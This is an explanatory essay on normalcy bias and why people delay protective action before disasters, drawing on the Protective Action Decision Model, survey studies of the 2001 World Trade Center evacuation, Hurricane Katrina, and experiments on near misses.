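# Normalcy bias and complacency before unprecedented disasters

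## How people get from a warning to an action

Normalcy bias is a proposed tendency to underestimate the chance or extent of a disaster because life has been normal so far. Writers on disasters use the term to explain why office workers finish an email after the fire alarm starts, or why a family stays in its house below a failing dam. Researchers dispute whether this tendency exists apart from more ordinary causes of delay. The family may have discounted the danger, but they may also have heard about it too late, had no car, or believed an official who said the dam would hold.

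Those explanations are hardest to separate in unprecedented events, which are larger than, or different in kind from, anything the people warned have experienced. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. If the years are independent, a household with a 30-year mortgage has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one, while someone who lives beside the same river for 70 years has roughly an even chance of never seeing one. So people can misjudge the risk even when they remember their experience accurately. The Machhu II dam in India failed in 1979 and killed as many as 10,000 people. The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Consequences of Dam or Levee Failure* (2019) reports that some people who received a warning stayed because they lived above the highest flood levels of their lifetimes.

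### From cue to perception

Many disaster researchers describe the path from warning to response with the Protective Action Decision Model, or PADM. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) bases the model on decades of studies of floods, hurricanes, eruptions and chemical accidents. A protective action is something people do to reduce harm from a threat, such as leaving, sheltering indoors or buying insurance.

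The process starts with an environmental cue, a social cue or a warning. An environmental cue is a direct sign of danger, such as smoke or rising water. A social cue is information a person draws from what others do, such as a neighbour loading a car. A warning is a message that travels from a source through a channel to a receiver. Environmental cues vary widely in clarity. A funnel cloud is unmistakable, but the sea drawing back from a beach before a tsunami is ambiguous, and ionizing radiation offers no cue at all. When the St. Francis Dam in California collapsed around midnight in March 1928, some people who heard the flood coming took it for a windstorm. The Bureau of Reclamation writes that they "could not conceive of a dam failure flood".

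A warning or other sign of danger has no effect unless people receive it, pay attention to it and understand it. Lindell and Perry call these steps exposure, attention and comprehension, and regard them as largely automatic. People who don't get through these steps have not discounted the danger. Mountains along parts of the Oregon coast, for example, block the federal weather radio signal. In Saragosa, Texas, tornado warnings on an English-language station missed residents who listened to Spanish-language ones. People may also receive a warning but not understand it because it uses a word like "hypocenter" or "millirem".

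Information that gets through shapes three sets of beliefs, the model's "core perceptions":

- **The threat.** How likely is it, and what would it do to me: death, injury, damage to the house, weeks without work or school? How often the hazard comes up in ordinary thought and conversation also seems to matter, apart from how large people judge the risk to be.
- **Protective actions.** Do they work, are they useful for anything else, and what do they demand in money, time, effort, skill and help from others?
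- **Stakeholders.** These are the authorities, scientists, journalists, employers and neighbours involved. Who among them knows the subject, who is trustworthy, and whose job is it to protect me? Earlier research had traced low levels of earthquake preparation to a belief that earthquakes were mainly the federal government's responsibility.

People form these beliefs quickly when they already have a schema for the hazard (organised knowledge about events of that type), as someone who has lived through several hurricanes does. When an event is unprecedented, people may have no schema for it, or may rely on their schema for a smaller event, as some people living downstream of the Machhu II dam seem to have done.

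### Five questions and a loop

The decision itself then runs through five questions.

*Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to?* If normalcy bias exists, much of its effect occurs at this stage. Lindell and Perry cite research in which people routinely kept trying to define their surroundings as "normal" despite evidence to the contrary. In *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies*, Mileti and Sorensen (2015) describe the typical first reaction to a warning as denial ("it is not happening to me"). Across many kinds of disaster, people who believe more firmly in the threat are more likely to respond to it.

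*Do I need to take protective action?* This question concerns how the threat will affect the person and how soon. Someone can accept that the river will flood and still think the water will stop two streets away.

*What can be done to achieve protection?* People search their memories, watch what others do, and look to the warning for advice, which often lacks detail. Notices about contaminated water commonly suggest boiling it before drinking, but don't say whether to boil water used for making ice, brushing teeth or rinsing vegetables.

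*What is the best method of protection?* Carrying on as usual is always an option. People answer this question by forming a plan, and an evacuation plan needs at least a destination, a route and a means of transport.

*Does protective action need to be taken now?* Acting costs money and disrupts the day, so people put it off until they are sure the danger is close. Many hurricane evacuees wait until the last minute and don't allow for how slowly traffic moves in a storm.

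When people are unsure about a warning, they stop and look for more information. They ask what they need to know, where and how to find it, and whether they need it now. Disaster researchers use the term "milling" for seeking information and comparing it with others before deciding whether to act. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on public warnings, describes milling as occurring in every type of hazard, whatever the source of the warning or the technology that delivers it. In a sudden emergency, people typically check a warning with a different source, through a different channel. After the first ash and steam eruptions of Mount St. Helens in 1980, many residents of the area monitored the radio four or more times a day.

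Milling, or seeking confirmation before acting, can help because people who confirm a warning may be more willing to follow it. It also takes time. According to Lindell and Perry, an ambiguous message can start a cycle of searching for information and weighing it that continues until it is too late to complete a protective action. People search less urgently when a danger has no date. A forecast of a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years gives them no reason to seek information immediately, so they follow the subject passively and are likely to continue that way until the earthquake.

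Someone who has answered all five questions may still not move, which to an observer looks like ignoring the warning. Lindell and Perry conclude that when people's behaviour differs from their intentions, the usual reason is an obstacle. Some people who wanted to leave had no safe destination or no safe route. Some households have no car, or one spouse has driven the only car to work. Other people cannot leave because of a disability. Families rarely leave until they are together or have at least spoken and agreed on a meeting place, and the National Academies add that households with pets wait until they can take the animals along.

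### Time needed and time available

Lead time is the time between a warning and the arrival of the danger. Officials and equipment use up part of the available time before the public hears anything. Mileti and Sorensen split the period after someone detects a threat into three: the time emergency managers take to issue a first warning, the time that warning takes to reach people, and the time people then take to begin protecting themselves. A household has control only over what happens after the alert reaches it. Counting lead time from that moment, it gets away safely if

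**time milling + time preparing + time travelling < lead time**

A hypothetical household of two adults, two children and a cat lives in a one-storey house near a river. At 1:40 a.m. a county-wide flood alert sounds on the adults' phones. They do not know that they have 90 minutes before water covers their street and the low road out of it at 3:10.

| Stage | What the household does | Minutes | Clock |
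|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, attention, comprehension | Wakes, silences one phone, reads the alert on the other | 5 | 1:45 |
| Is the threat real? | Looks out and sees only rain; searches for news; rings a neighbour, who does not answer | 13 | 1:58 |
| Do we need to act? | Hunts for the street on a flood map; recalls that the river has reached the park but never the houses | 10 | 2:08 |
| What can we do? | Thinks of driving away, going to a neighbour's upper floor, or staying | 4 | 2:12 |
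| What is best? | Settles on a sister's house uphill and phones until she answers | 8 | 2:20 |
| Must we do it now? | Waits for an update; sees two cars leave the street | 15 | 2:35 |
| Preparing | Wakes the children, packs medicines, catches the cat | 25 | 3:00 |
| Travelling | Drives to the sister's house | 20 | 3:20 |

The household needs 100 minutes, but the water reaches the car halfway through the drive. The family spends 50 of those minutes deciding whether and how to act. None of the steps is foolish, although waiting 15 minutes for an update is a gamble. An investigator who knew only that the family drove off 80 minutes after an alert might well attribute the delay to normalcy bias.

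Small changes would have reversed the outcome. Lindell and Perry point out that mental and practical preparation can overlap, because one person can pack while another makes calls. If the family had packed during its 15-minute wait, it would have reached the sister's house at 3:05. If the alert had listed the streets at risk, the family would not have had to search for a map.

The invented family is slow compared with the population in an example from the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Emergency planning data*, part of the documentation for a computer model of flood deaths. In that example, half the population has taken protective action within eight minutes of a first alert. But hard data on how long the stages take are scarce. In 2012 Lindell and Perry knew of no research on how long the mental part of preparation lasts, and in 2018 the National Academies found no study of a community-wide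 warning that established whether people take longer to start at night.

Deaths from dam failures generally fall with distance downstream. The Bureau of Reclamation attributes this to the flood taking longer to arrive than officials and residents need for warning and evacuation. Teton Dam in Idaho failed just before noon on a Saturday in June 1976, while people at the site watched. Officials ordered an evacuation 30 minutes to an hour before the breach was complete, and more than 30,000 people left. Eleven died, five of them from causes other than the water, such as heart attacks and gunshot wounds. Some of the victims had got out safely and gone back for possessions. At the St. Francis Dam, the flood took about five minutes to reach a power station 1.4 miles downstream, where 28 workers lived with their families. Three people survived. Nobody had warned the residents, so a better attitude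 to risk would not have helped those who died.

How much time people think they have also affects how quickly they act. People who believe they have time to spare spend it gathering information and protecting property, and they move faster as the danger gets close. According to research reviewed by the National Academies, the best lead time for a tornado warning is between 15 and just over 30 minutes. With much more than that, people become less likely to follow the advice promptly. An extra hour of warning therefore probably adds less than an hour to their margin of safety.

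### Inadequate information or defective thinking

Lindell and Perry read the research as suggesting that responses go wrong more often because of inadequate information than because of "defective cognitive processing", and they add that panic is rare. They make this judgement in one sentence, with no citation or count of cases, so it is best taken as the opinion of two people who know the literature very well.

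The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania gives some support to the view that poor information explains how people respond to warnings better than normalcy bias does. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, report that more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave, and that 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. Poor information can lead too many or too few people to leave, whereas a general tendency to assume that all is normal would lead too few to leave.

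Robyn Wilson, a professor of risk assessment and decision science at Ohio State University, takes a different view. Wilson told the broadcaster SCETV that researchers used to blame inaction on an "information deficit" and that the theory "has been debunked". With so much information within reach, Wilson thinks the hard part is framing it so that people act. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Wilson's example is a person who lacks facts about a hurricane and its severity, while Lindell and Perry also count as information which streets are at risk, what to do, where to go and how to get there. A household can have plenty of radar images and still know none of this. But if "inadequate information" covers every message that failed to persuade, no case could count against Lindell and Perry's claim. The claim is useful only where someone can identify what people did not know.

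### How well the model predicts

The PADM is related to protection motivation theory, which is older and came out of research on health behaviour. *Stay in Risk Area* describes two appraisals in that theory, a threat appraisal of the danger and a coping appraisal of one's ability to avoid harm from it. Coping appraisal includes response efficacy, the belief that a recommended action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry the action out. Lindell and Perry keep response efficacy and widen it to include protection of property and usefulness for other purposes. They regard self-efficacy as a trait of the person, and instead look at how people perceive the action's cost and the time, skill and help from others it requires. This lets a researcher compare several actions and find out which ones people have wrong ideas about. Lindell and Perry concede that self-efficacy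 may be more useful for a single demanding task such as losing weight. The PADM also covers what happens before any appraisal, such as when people don't hear a siren or get a message in the wrong language.

Later tests have tended to confirm that beliefs about the action matter, but have given less support to the idea that fear of the threat drives behaviour. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* (Heath, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports telephone surveys of 400 residents in each of four years between 1995 and 2012, in a petrochemical community at risk of chemical releases. Residents' views of the protective action and of what stakeholders expected predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors, but their perceptions of the threat did not. Familiarity may explain part of this, since a local safety campaign used a cartoonish spokesman, Wally Wise Guy, whose whole message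 was to shelter in place, and residents' views of him were associated with their intentions. The surveys measured what people said they would do, which is weaker evidence than what they did.

Studies of other hazards have found similar results, with exceptions. In a survey about an imaginary hurricane, *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* found that response efficacy and the expectation of getting hurt at home were the strongest predictors of an intention to leave. For wildfires in the United States, *From risk perception to readiness* found that self-efficacy and knowing how to prepare mattered more than perceived risk. A Dutch survey of 1,115 people, *Citizens' Perceptions of Flood Hazard Adjustments*, linked intentions to prepare with perceived efficacy, but did not find the link with low perceived cost that the PADM predicts. Lindell and Perry had already seen the same result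 in earthquake studies, and suspected that the actions studied cost too little for cost to have a detectable effect. Threat is a better predictor in real hurricanes. Evidence Aid's *Factors that influence an individual’s decision to evacuate before a hurricane* (2024) summarises a meta-analysis of 49 studies, by Lindell and two co-workers, which found that official warnings, visible cues and the expectation of personal harm all made people more likely to leave.

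The links between the parts of the PADM are in more doubt than the parts themselves. According to the model, a cue changes behaviour by first changing what people believe. *The influence of environmental cues on behavioral response (2025)* tested this by surveying New York State residents at three points in the COVID-19 pandemic. Signs requiring masks or distancing, and hand-sanitising stations, were associated with more masking, distancing and hand-cleaning, but perceived threat did not explain the effect. The test is a little unfair to the model, because a sign that requires a mask is a rule as well as a cue. After the 2023 train derailment and chemical release at East Palestine, Ohio, *What drives household protective actions in an industrial crisis?* found that environmental cues mattered little, while social cues and whether people thought the authorities were fair and open mattered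 more.

It is also unsettled where perceptions of threat come from. *The antecedents of risk perception in the context of natural hazards*, a meta-analysis published by Theodorou, Milani and colleagues in June 2026, covers this earlier step but does not test the PADM as a whole. Factors that tie a person to the particular risk, such as knowledge and past experience, had the largest number of medium and large effects. Age, income and other demographic factors had small effects. Earlier reviews had disagreed about experience. In some studies it raised people's sense of risk, and in others people who had coped with one event expected to cope with the next.

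Some studies in Lindell and Perry's review found no relation between perceived risk and preparation. They write that it is "not entirely clear" what motivates people to protect themselves, or whether the three core perceptions in their model explain enough of the variation between households. Researchers who tested the predicted causal chain from experience to perceived risk to action found that perceived risk explained only part of the effect of experience on action.

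They also expect few people to follow every stage in order. A source with enough credibility or power can get people to evacuate immediately without giving a reason or describing alternatives. The model is therefore harder to refute, since a missing stage does not count against it. This kind of compliance also suggests a danger that the five questions leave out, which is that people who trust an official enough to leave at once may, for the same reason, stay when the official says they are safe.

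## The World Trade Center, 2001: why people delayed leaving

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew airliners into both towers of the World Trade Center in New York. The first plane hit the north tower at 8:46 and the second hit the south tower 16 minutes later. The south tower collapsed at 9:59 and the north tower at 10:28. Averill, Mileti and colleagues (2005) estimate that about 17,400 people were in the towers at the first impact and that about 2,150 of them died. These estimates come from *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, the evacuation volume of the official investigation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

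Delay mattered much less in the north tower than in the south tower. The plane that hit the north tower destroyed all three stairwells down to floor 92, and none of the more than 1,300 people above floor 91 got out, however fast they reacted. Most people on lower floors had enough time to leave, but about 107 of them died. Everyone in the south tower had 16 minutes to leave before the second plane hit. About three-quarters of the people above floor 78, the lowest floor it hit, got below that floor in time. About 630 people died in the south tower, and only 11 of them had started below floor 78.

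Half the north tower's survivors left their floor within 3 minutes of noticing that something was wrong. On floors 77 to 91, near the impact, the median was 5 minutes. The most common delay survivors reported was a minute or less, but averages were higher, at 5 to 7 minutes, because a few people took more than half an hour. In the south tower, the medians were 4 minutes on the lower floors and 5 on the middle floors. The top third of the south tower had the shortest average in either building, 4.2 minutes, but only because most of those who waited there died and could not be interviewed.

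### "Please return to your offices"

People in the south tower knew that something had happened in the north tower, but many did not know whether it affected them. The fire plan gave them no reason to think it did, since only people on the burning floor and the adjacent floors were to move a few floors down while everyone else stayed.

At about 9:00, staff in the south tower's lobby announced over the loudspeakers that there was a fire in the other building. Survivors remembered being told, "WTC 2 is secure. Please return to your offices." Two minutes later, a second announcement said people could begin an orderly evacuation if "conditions on your floor warrant". A plane hit the south tower within a minute. According to Averill and colleagues, the staff had to consider how a second crowd would affect people escaping from the north tower and the rescuers going in. Police of the Port Authority,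 the agency responsible for the complex, had already given the opposite advice, telling south tower callers at 8:49 and 8:53 to get everybody out.

Most of the south tower's survivors had started down before the first announcement. Some of them turned back, delaying their escape because an official source had told them they were safe. One worker took a lift back to an office on a floor in the 30s and was telling a spouse by phone that everything was fine when the plane struck. Others kept walking down because a fire warden told them to ignore the message, or because they did not want to hold up the people behind them. The surveys probably understate the harm the announcements caused, since anyone who obeyed and returned to an office above floor 78 was unlikely to survive to be surveyed.

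In the north tower, staff repeatedly ordered an evacuation over the loudspeakers, but most people did not hear the orders because the crash had wrecked the communications equipment.

### What people did before they left

Three research teams asked survivors about the minutes before they left. Averill and colleagues interviewed 803 people by telephone, chosen at random from lists of building-pass holders, so their sample is the most representative. They also conducted about 225 longer interviews in person and six focus groups. *The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011), from Columbia University, analysed questionnaires from 1,444 evacuees. Some had volunteered to take part, and 17% belonged to their company's fire safety team. A team from the British universities of Greenwich, Ulster and Liverpool interviewed 271 evacuees at length. *The UK 9/11 evacuation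 study* (McConnell, Boyce and colleagues, 2010) covers the 126 who had been in the north tower.

| Study and tower | People | Collected belongings | Searched for others | Kept working | Time before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averill and colleagues, north | 440 | 46% | 23% | 3% | Median 3 to 5 minutes |
| Averill and colleagues, south | 363 | 57% | 32% | 6% | Median 4 to 5 minutes on lower and middle floors |
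| Gershon and colleagues, both | 1,444 | 40% | 26% | Not reported | Mean 6 minutes |
| McConnell and colleagues, north | 126 | 51% | 10% | 3% | 85% within 8 minutes |

The times agree well, considering that they are based on memory. The Columbia respondents filled in their questionnaires about two years after the attack, using a printed timeline of the morning to help them remember. The British team placed each departure between known events, such as the two impacts, instead of asking for an exact minute. Two questions in the NIST survey give some idea of the error, because they produced different figures, 86% and 91%, for the share of south tower survivors who had started to leave before the second plane hit.

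In the British sample, the most common first response was to look for information (25%), followed by collecting belongings (18%) and telling others to leave (15%). Only 10% headed for an exit at once. According to the Columbia figures, people in the north tower on average noticed something at 8:46, decided to leave at 8:51 and left at 8:52. They spent about five minutes deciding and one getting ready, which suggests that collecting belongings was not the main cause of delay.

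People spent much of this time milling. At least 70% of those in the NIST survey talked to others before leaving. In each tower, about four in ten of those who looked for information did not learn what they wanted to know.

Some people also delayed leaving to help others, so a slow start is weak evidence of complacency. About a third of survivors in the telephone survey helped someone before setting out. In the Columbia study, members of fire safety teams and people with military, police or emergency experience were more likely than others to start late. Gershon and colleagues think they were probably taking charge of others.

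### Fear and delay

Averill and colleagues used the telephone interviews to build a causal model of what lengthened the delay. The model is a set of linear equations in which a factor can affect delay directly or through another factor. The factors were the person's floor, the environmental cues they noticed (smoke, debris, a swaying building), information they received without asking, how much danger they felt they were in, whether they sought information, and what they did before leaving. Together these explained 49% of the variation in delay in the north tower and 56% in the south, which is a lot for a study of evacuation. Part of this result is trivial, because anything people did before leaving took time and so added to the delay.

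In the north tower, people who were higher up or saw more signs of damage were more likely to seek information, which led to preparations that delayed their departure. In the south tower, feeling at risk was an additional step. People who were higher up or saw more signs of damage felt more at risk, and those who felt more at risk sought more information and did more to prepare, so they left later. Feeling at risk did not directly affect how soon people left in either tower.

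In this model, people who feared the danger searched for information, and the search delayed their leaving. Denial does not easily explain this. If people stayed because they refused to believe in the danger, those who did believe in it should have left first. Someone can be sure that something terrible has happened and still not know what it was, whether it will reach them, or which stairwell is free of smoke. In terms of the Protective Action Decision Model, they have answered only the first of five questions.

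In *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, Kuligowski and Mileti (2009) found the same pattern in a path analysis of the telephone data. People took longer to leave if they took the event more seriously, saw more cues, obtained or sought more information, or did more things before leaving.

Averill and colleagues call the effect of perceived risk on information-seeking slight, and their equation explains only a quarter of the variation in information-seeking. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who stayed longer had more time to see smoke and become frightened. In the south tower, the share who thought their own lives were at risk rose from 29% at first awareness to 42% before they left. The researchers treat delay as an effect of seeing more cues in their first model, but as a cause in a second model, which covers the time people spent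 on the stairs.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. In the Columbia survey, people who at first judged the situation serious had nearly four times the odds of starting to leave quickly. The wording may explain some of this, because the researchers describe these people as thinking that the event was serious and that they would have to evacuate immediately, which measures an intention to leave as well as a belief about danger. In the British sample, people who carried on working or collected their belongings rated their own risk lower than people who did not.

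Kuligowski's later work suggests how both findings could be true. *Terror Defeated* (Kuligowski, 2011), a dissertation based on 245 of the British interviews, describes how people interpret what they see and hear in light of their training, experience and responsibility for others. They decide whether there is a threat, then whether they are at risk themselves. Kuligowski's *Model Building* describes a version for computer simulations, which uses perceived risk to place each person in a "normal", "investigating" or "evacuating" state. On that view, a little fear makes people stop work and start asking questions, and more fear makes them stop asking and leave. Linear equations cannot show an effect that changes direction in this way. The explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from how the model works, and the surveys did not test it.

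### The bombing of 1993

In 1993, terrorists had bombed the garage under the towers, killing six people. The explosion disabled the emergency communications, smoke filled the stairwells, and the stairwell lights later failed. People on upper floors took one and a half to three hours to get out. Gershon and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that the median time before people started to leave was similar in 1993 and 2001, but that some people in the north tower waited as long as four hours in 1993.

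Gershon and colleagues also repeat a report that firefighters in 1993 found workers at their desks six hours after an order to evacuate. This conflicts with the account by Averill and colleagues, in which the office floors were empty within about four hours and the building had no working system for giving central instructions, so the report may not be reliable evidence of normalcy bias.

After the 1993 bombing, the Port Authority improved the stairwells, put down glow-in-the-dark markings and trained fire wardens. Evacuees in 2001 said the markings were among the things that helped them most. Other occupants received little training. Two-thirds of the people in the NIST survey had taken part in a fire drill during the previous year, but 82% of them did not enter a stairwell during the drills, and New York law barred employers and building managers from making them do so. About half of all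 occupants had never used the stairs. Half of the Columbia respondents were not confident of getting out without directions from fire or security staff, which helps to explain why people waited for instructions.

About one survivor in six had also been in the towers during the 1993 bombing, and they drew different lessons from it. One person from a floor in the 70s of the north tower decided there was no point in staying and left as fast as possible. Another, also from a floor in the 70s, remembered 1993 and waited for instructions. A south tower worker had learned "to not trust the Port Authority's announcements" and ignored the one at 9:00. Experience of a smaller disaster helped this worker because its lesson happened to apply in 2001.

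### Did survivors freeze or deny the danger?

Surveys show that most survivors began leaving within minutes and very few went on working, although popular accounts of the attack often say that most people froze at their desks or refused to believe what was happening. In *Evacuating Damaged and Destroyed Buildings on 9/11*, Groeger, Stellman and colleagues surveyed evacuees from the towers and more than 30 other buildings. A third said that fear or panic had overwhelmed them at some point, which people in denial would not have reported.

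Many people did underestimate the danger. When they first became aware that something had happened, 59% of north tower survivors did not think their own lives were at risk, even though most had felt the building move. Only 18% of the Columbia respondents thought their building might collapse. One north tower worker felt safe because of documentaries about the building and went back to a fax machine to resend some documents. But people did not need to understand the danger to leave. Half of the Columbia respondents said one reason they left was that someone had told them to.

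Two people in the British sample are the clearest candidates for normalcy bias. Five of the 126 had still not started to leave when the second plane hit. Smoke or flames had blocked the way for three of them. The other two, on lower floors, had felt the first impact but did not believe they were in danger.

None of the surveys' lists of activities includes standing still, so the surveys could have missed people who froze for a moment. One man in the south tower did describe himself and his colleagues as "kind of paralyzed", and said they did not know whether to close the desk and leave, and were looking for guidance. The surveys also have a larger gap, because nearly all the people who were still above floor 78 of the south tower at 9:03 died. They were about a quarter of those who had started there. Some may have denied the danger, and others may have believed the announcement or stayed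 to help a colleague, but surveys of survivors cannot establish how many did each.

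## Hurricane Katrina, 2005: what earlier storms had taught people

Most of the people Hurricane Katrina threatened in August 2005 lived in areas prone to hurricanes. The National Weather Service's *Service Assessment Hurricane Katrina* (2006) gives 19 years as the average interval between major hurricanes (Category 3 or higher on a five-step scale of wind speed) in the New Orleans area. But the flood was far larger than most residents had seen. Katrina came ashore in southeast Louisiana at 6:10 a.m. on Monday, 29 August. Levees and floodwalls around New Orleans failed, and within about a day water covered roughly 80% of the city, in places nearly 20 feet deep. On the Mississippi coast the storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, reached almost 28 feet.

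*Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina* (Knabb, Rhome and Brown, 2023), the National Hurricane Center's official account, puts the deaths at 1,392. Earlier versions gave more than 1,800. The storm killed 520 people directly. Another 565 died of indirect causes, more than half of them cardiovascular, and the records for the other 307 do not identify a cause. Most of Louisiana's dead were over 60.

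### The forecasts and the evacuation order

| Local time | Event | Hours before landfall |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 3 p.m. | Forecasters move the expected track about 150 nautical miles west, to the north-central Gulf coast | 63 |
| Friday, 10 p.m. | They forecast that a major hurricane will hit southeast Louisiana | 56 |
| Saturday, 10 a.m. | Hurricane watch for New Orleans | 44 |
| Saturday, 10 p.m. | Hurricane warning | 32 |
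| Sunday, 10:11 a.m. | Bulletin predicting "devastating damage" | 20 |
| Sunday, 11 a.m. | Mayor orders everyone to leave New Orleans | 19 |
| Sunday, 4 p.m. | Forecasters warn that water could come over some levees | 14 |

The forecasts were unusually good. Louisiana's emergency managers estimated that they needed 48 to 72 hours to evacuate vulnerable people from New Orleans, and the Friday night forecast gave them 56. On Saturday evening Max Mayfield, the director of the National Hurricane Center, called Mayor Ray Nagin and the governors of Louisiana and Mississippi to warn them that the storm could kill a great many people. Nagin had asked residents that day to leave, but he did not order them to until Sunday. The order, the first mandatory evacuation in the city's history, left less than half the time that the state's planners thought necessary.

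Robert Ricks, a forecaster in the weather service's local office, wrote the Sunday morning bulletin using a template that colleagues in Tampa had developed in the 1990s. The bulletin predicted that "most of the area will be uninhabitable for weeks". According to WBRZ's *The urgent warning before Katrina that changed weather forecasts* (2025), the wording was so dire that people at first doubted that it was genuine. The National Weather Service judged the bulletin highly effective in getting residents to obey evacuation orders, based on interviews with emergency managers and broadcasters. However, the mayor gave his order within the hour, so nobody can separate the bulletin's effect from that of the order.

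The bulletin was also almost entirely about wind. Ricks described failing roofs, windows blowing out and trees snapping, but did not mention the levees or flooding. Knabb and colleagues think that most of the city had only Category 1 or 2 winds. A resident could have been right to trust a solid house to withstand the wind and still have drowned. People who had stayed also got contradictory advice. During the storm, forecasters told them in wind warnings to shelter on the lowest floor and in flood statements to go to the highest, sometimes in the same counties.

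The National Weather Service puts the evacuation rate at nearly 80%, without defining the area. Knabb and colleagues report that more than 1.2 million people between southeast Louisiana and Alabama were under some kind of evacuation order, but that it is not clear how many left. If 80% is right for the city, which had roughly 450,000 residents, then about 90,000 people stayed. Even so, 80% is a high rate. Karaye, Horney and colleagues (2019) found in *Determinants of Hurricane Evacuation from a Large Representative Sample* that 36% of the Gulf Coast residents affected by the 2017 hurricanes had evacuated, though many of the affected residents probably lived in areas where nobody had been told to leave.

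### People who could not leave

Two weeks after the storm, researchers from the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard interviewed 680 evacuees in Houston-area shelters. About six in ten had still been at home when Katrina struck. About a third of these people said their main reason for staying was that they had no car or other way to leave. Roughly one in eight was too ill or disabled to go, or was caring for someone who was. A little over a quarter had thought the storm and its aftermath would not be so bad, and about one in ten had not wanted to leave. Around a quarter of the evacuees had never heard the evacuation order, and others had heard it but said it did not include information on how to get out.

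The sample leaves out people who stayed and died, and people who had the money or relatives to avoid a shelter. It therefore probably overstates how often lack of transport kept people in the city. Respondents also had to give one main reason, even if they had several. A man with no car who also doubted the forecast, for example, had little reason to spend Sunday looking for a lift. Still, this is the best available evidence on the question, and respondents cited obstacles to leaving more often than underestimating the danger, by roughly five to three.

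In July 2004 federal, state and local planners rehearsed their response to an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, which flooded most of New Orleans. They described the danger in detail and assumed that many residents would have no transport. Yet when Katrina came, the authorities opened the Superdome, a sports stadium, to people who could not get out, but made few organised efforts to drive them out of the city.

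Outside observers tended to think that those who stayed had made a bad choice. For *Why Did They "Choose" to Stay?*, Stephens, Hamedani and colleagues (2009) asked 461 observers, including relief workers, to describe people who had left New Orleans and people who had stayed. The observers described those who left as independent and in control, and those who stayed as passive. The researchers also analysed interviews with 79 survivors. Those who had left talked about choice and control, while those who had stayed talked about looking after others, being strong and trusting in God, and did not describe themselves as passive. The interviews took place after the storm, so some of these accounts may reflect survivors' attempts to make sense of what had happened to them. The finding about observers does not have that weakness, and it bears directly on normalcy bias because outsiders are usually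 the ones who apply the term.

### Camille and Ivan

The people most likely to have been overconfident were those who had a car, heard the warnings and stayed because of their experience with an earlier storm. On the Mississippi coast, that storm was Hurricane Camille, a Category 5 that killed about 140 people on the Gulf Coast in 1969. Many residents had measured every later storm against it. After Katrina, people on the coast said bitterly that Camille had killed more people in 2005 than in 1969, meaning that people had stayed in houses Camille had spared.

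The comparison with Camille misled people because Katrina was a much larger storm. Knabb and colleagues explain that Camille had stronger winds and produced a comparably high surge, but it was far more compact, so the surge hit a much narrower stretch of coast. Katrina's surge was 24 to 28 feet across a band about 20 miles wide, and 17 to 22 feet along the eastern half of the Mississippi coast. In many places it ran at least six miles inland. A house might have stayed dry in 1969 only because it stood some miles outside Camille's worst surge, but its owner could not have known that just from its staying dry.

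The categories made things worse because they rank hurricanes by wind. Katrina had weakened to Category 3 by landfall, so anyone who went by category would have expected a less severe storm than Camille. Ricks wrote that Katrina rivalled Camille in intensity, and the National Hurricane Center added that Katrina was larger, which mattered most for the surge.

No one knows how many people died because of Camille's reputation. The evidence is mostly what survivors and local officials said afterwards, and the people who died because they felt safe could not be asked. People who remembered Camille could easily imagine a terrible hurricane, but they assumed that no storm could be worse than Camille.

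New Orleans had a more recent precedent in Hurricane Ivan. As it approached in September 2004, hundreds of thousands of people left the area. Traffic was so heavy that some families took ten hours or more to reach Baton Rouge, about 80 miles away. Ivan then turned east and came ashore in Alabama. Families had missed work and paid for fuel and motels, and their houses were undamaged.

In terms of the Protective Action Decision Model, Ivan could have changed two beliefs. It was evidence that a forecast hurricane may not arrive, and much stronger evidence of how hard evacuating can be. A family that stayed home in 2005 because it dreaded another ten hours in a hot car with a sick grandparent may still have thought Katrina was dangerous.

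Officials drew a different lesson from Ivan and redesigned Louisiana's plan for turning all motorway lanes outbound. Traffic moved much better in 2005. So the same false alarm may have kept some families at home while making it easier for others to leave.

### Experiments on near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University, with several co-workers, have tested whether escapes of this kind make people less careful. They define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not.

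*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) describes a first experiment in which people imagined that they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to buy flood insurance. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 business students and people with an interest in risk were split into three groups. One group learned nothing about past storms, a second learned of a near miss the previous year, and a third learned of near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew of a near miss were less likely to buy insurance. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, this was true of specialists in risk and natural disasters as well as of the general public.

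The experiment was small, with a hundred people in three groups. If the groups were equal and the choice was a plain yes or no, two of them would have to differ by about 24 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The second experiment is therefore an important check. Researchers asked the same kinds of people whether they would evacuate from an approaching hurricane, and varied the stated probability of damage. The near-miss effect was again strong.

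Sandman (2014) points out in *Interpreting near misses* that whether people are wrong to lower their estimate of a risk after near misses depends on what they already know. Suppose a homeowner doesn't know whether a close hurricane floods the house one time in ten or one time in two, and thinks the two equally likely. The chance of a flood in the next close hurricane is then 30%. After three close hurricanes without a flood, the homeowner should put about 85% on the safer possibility, which lowers the chance of a flood next time to about 16%. This is ordinary learning, but if the homeowner had known from the start that the chance was 30%, three lucky escapes would not change it.

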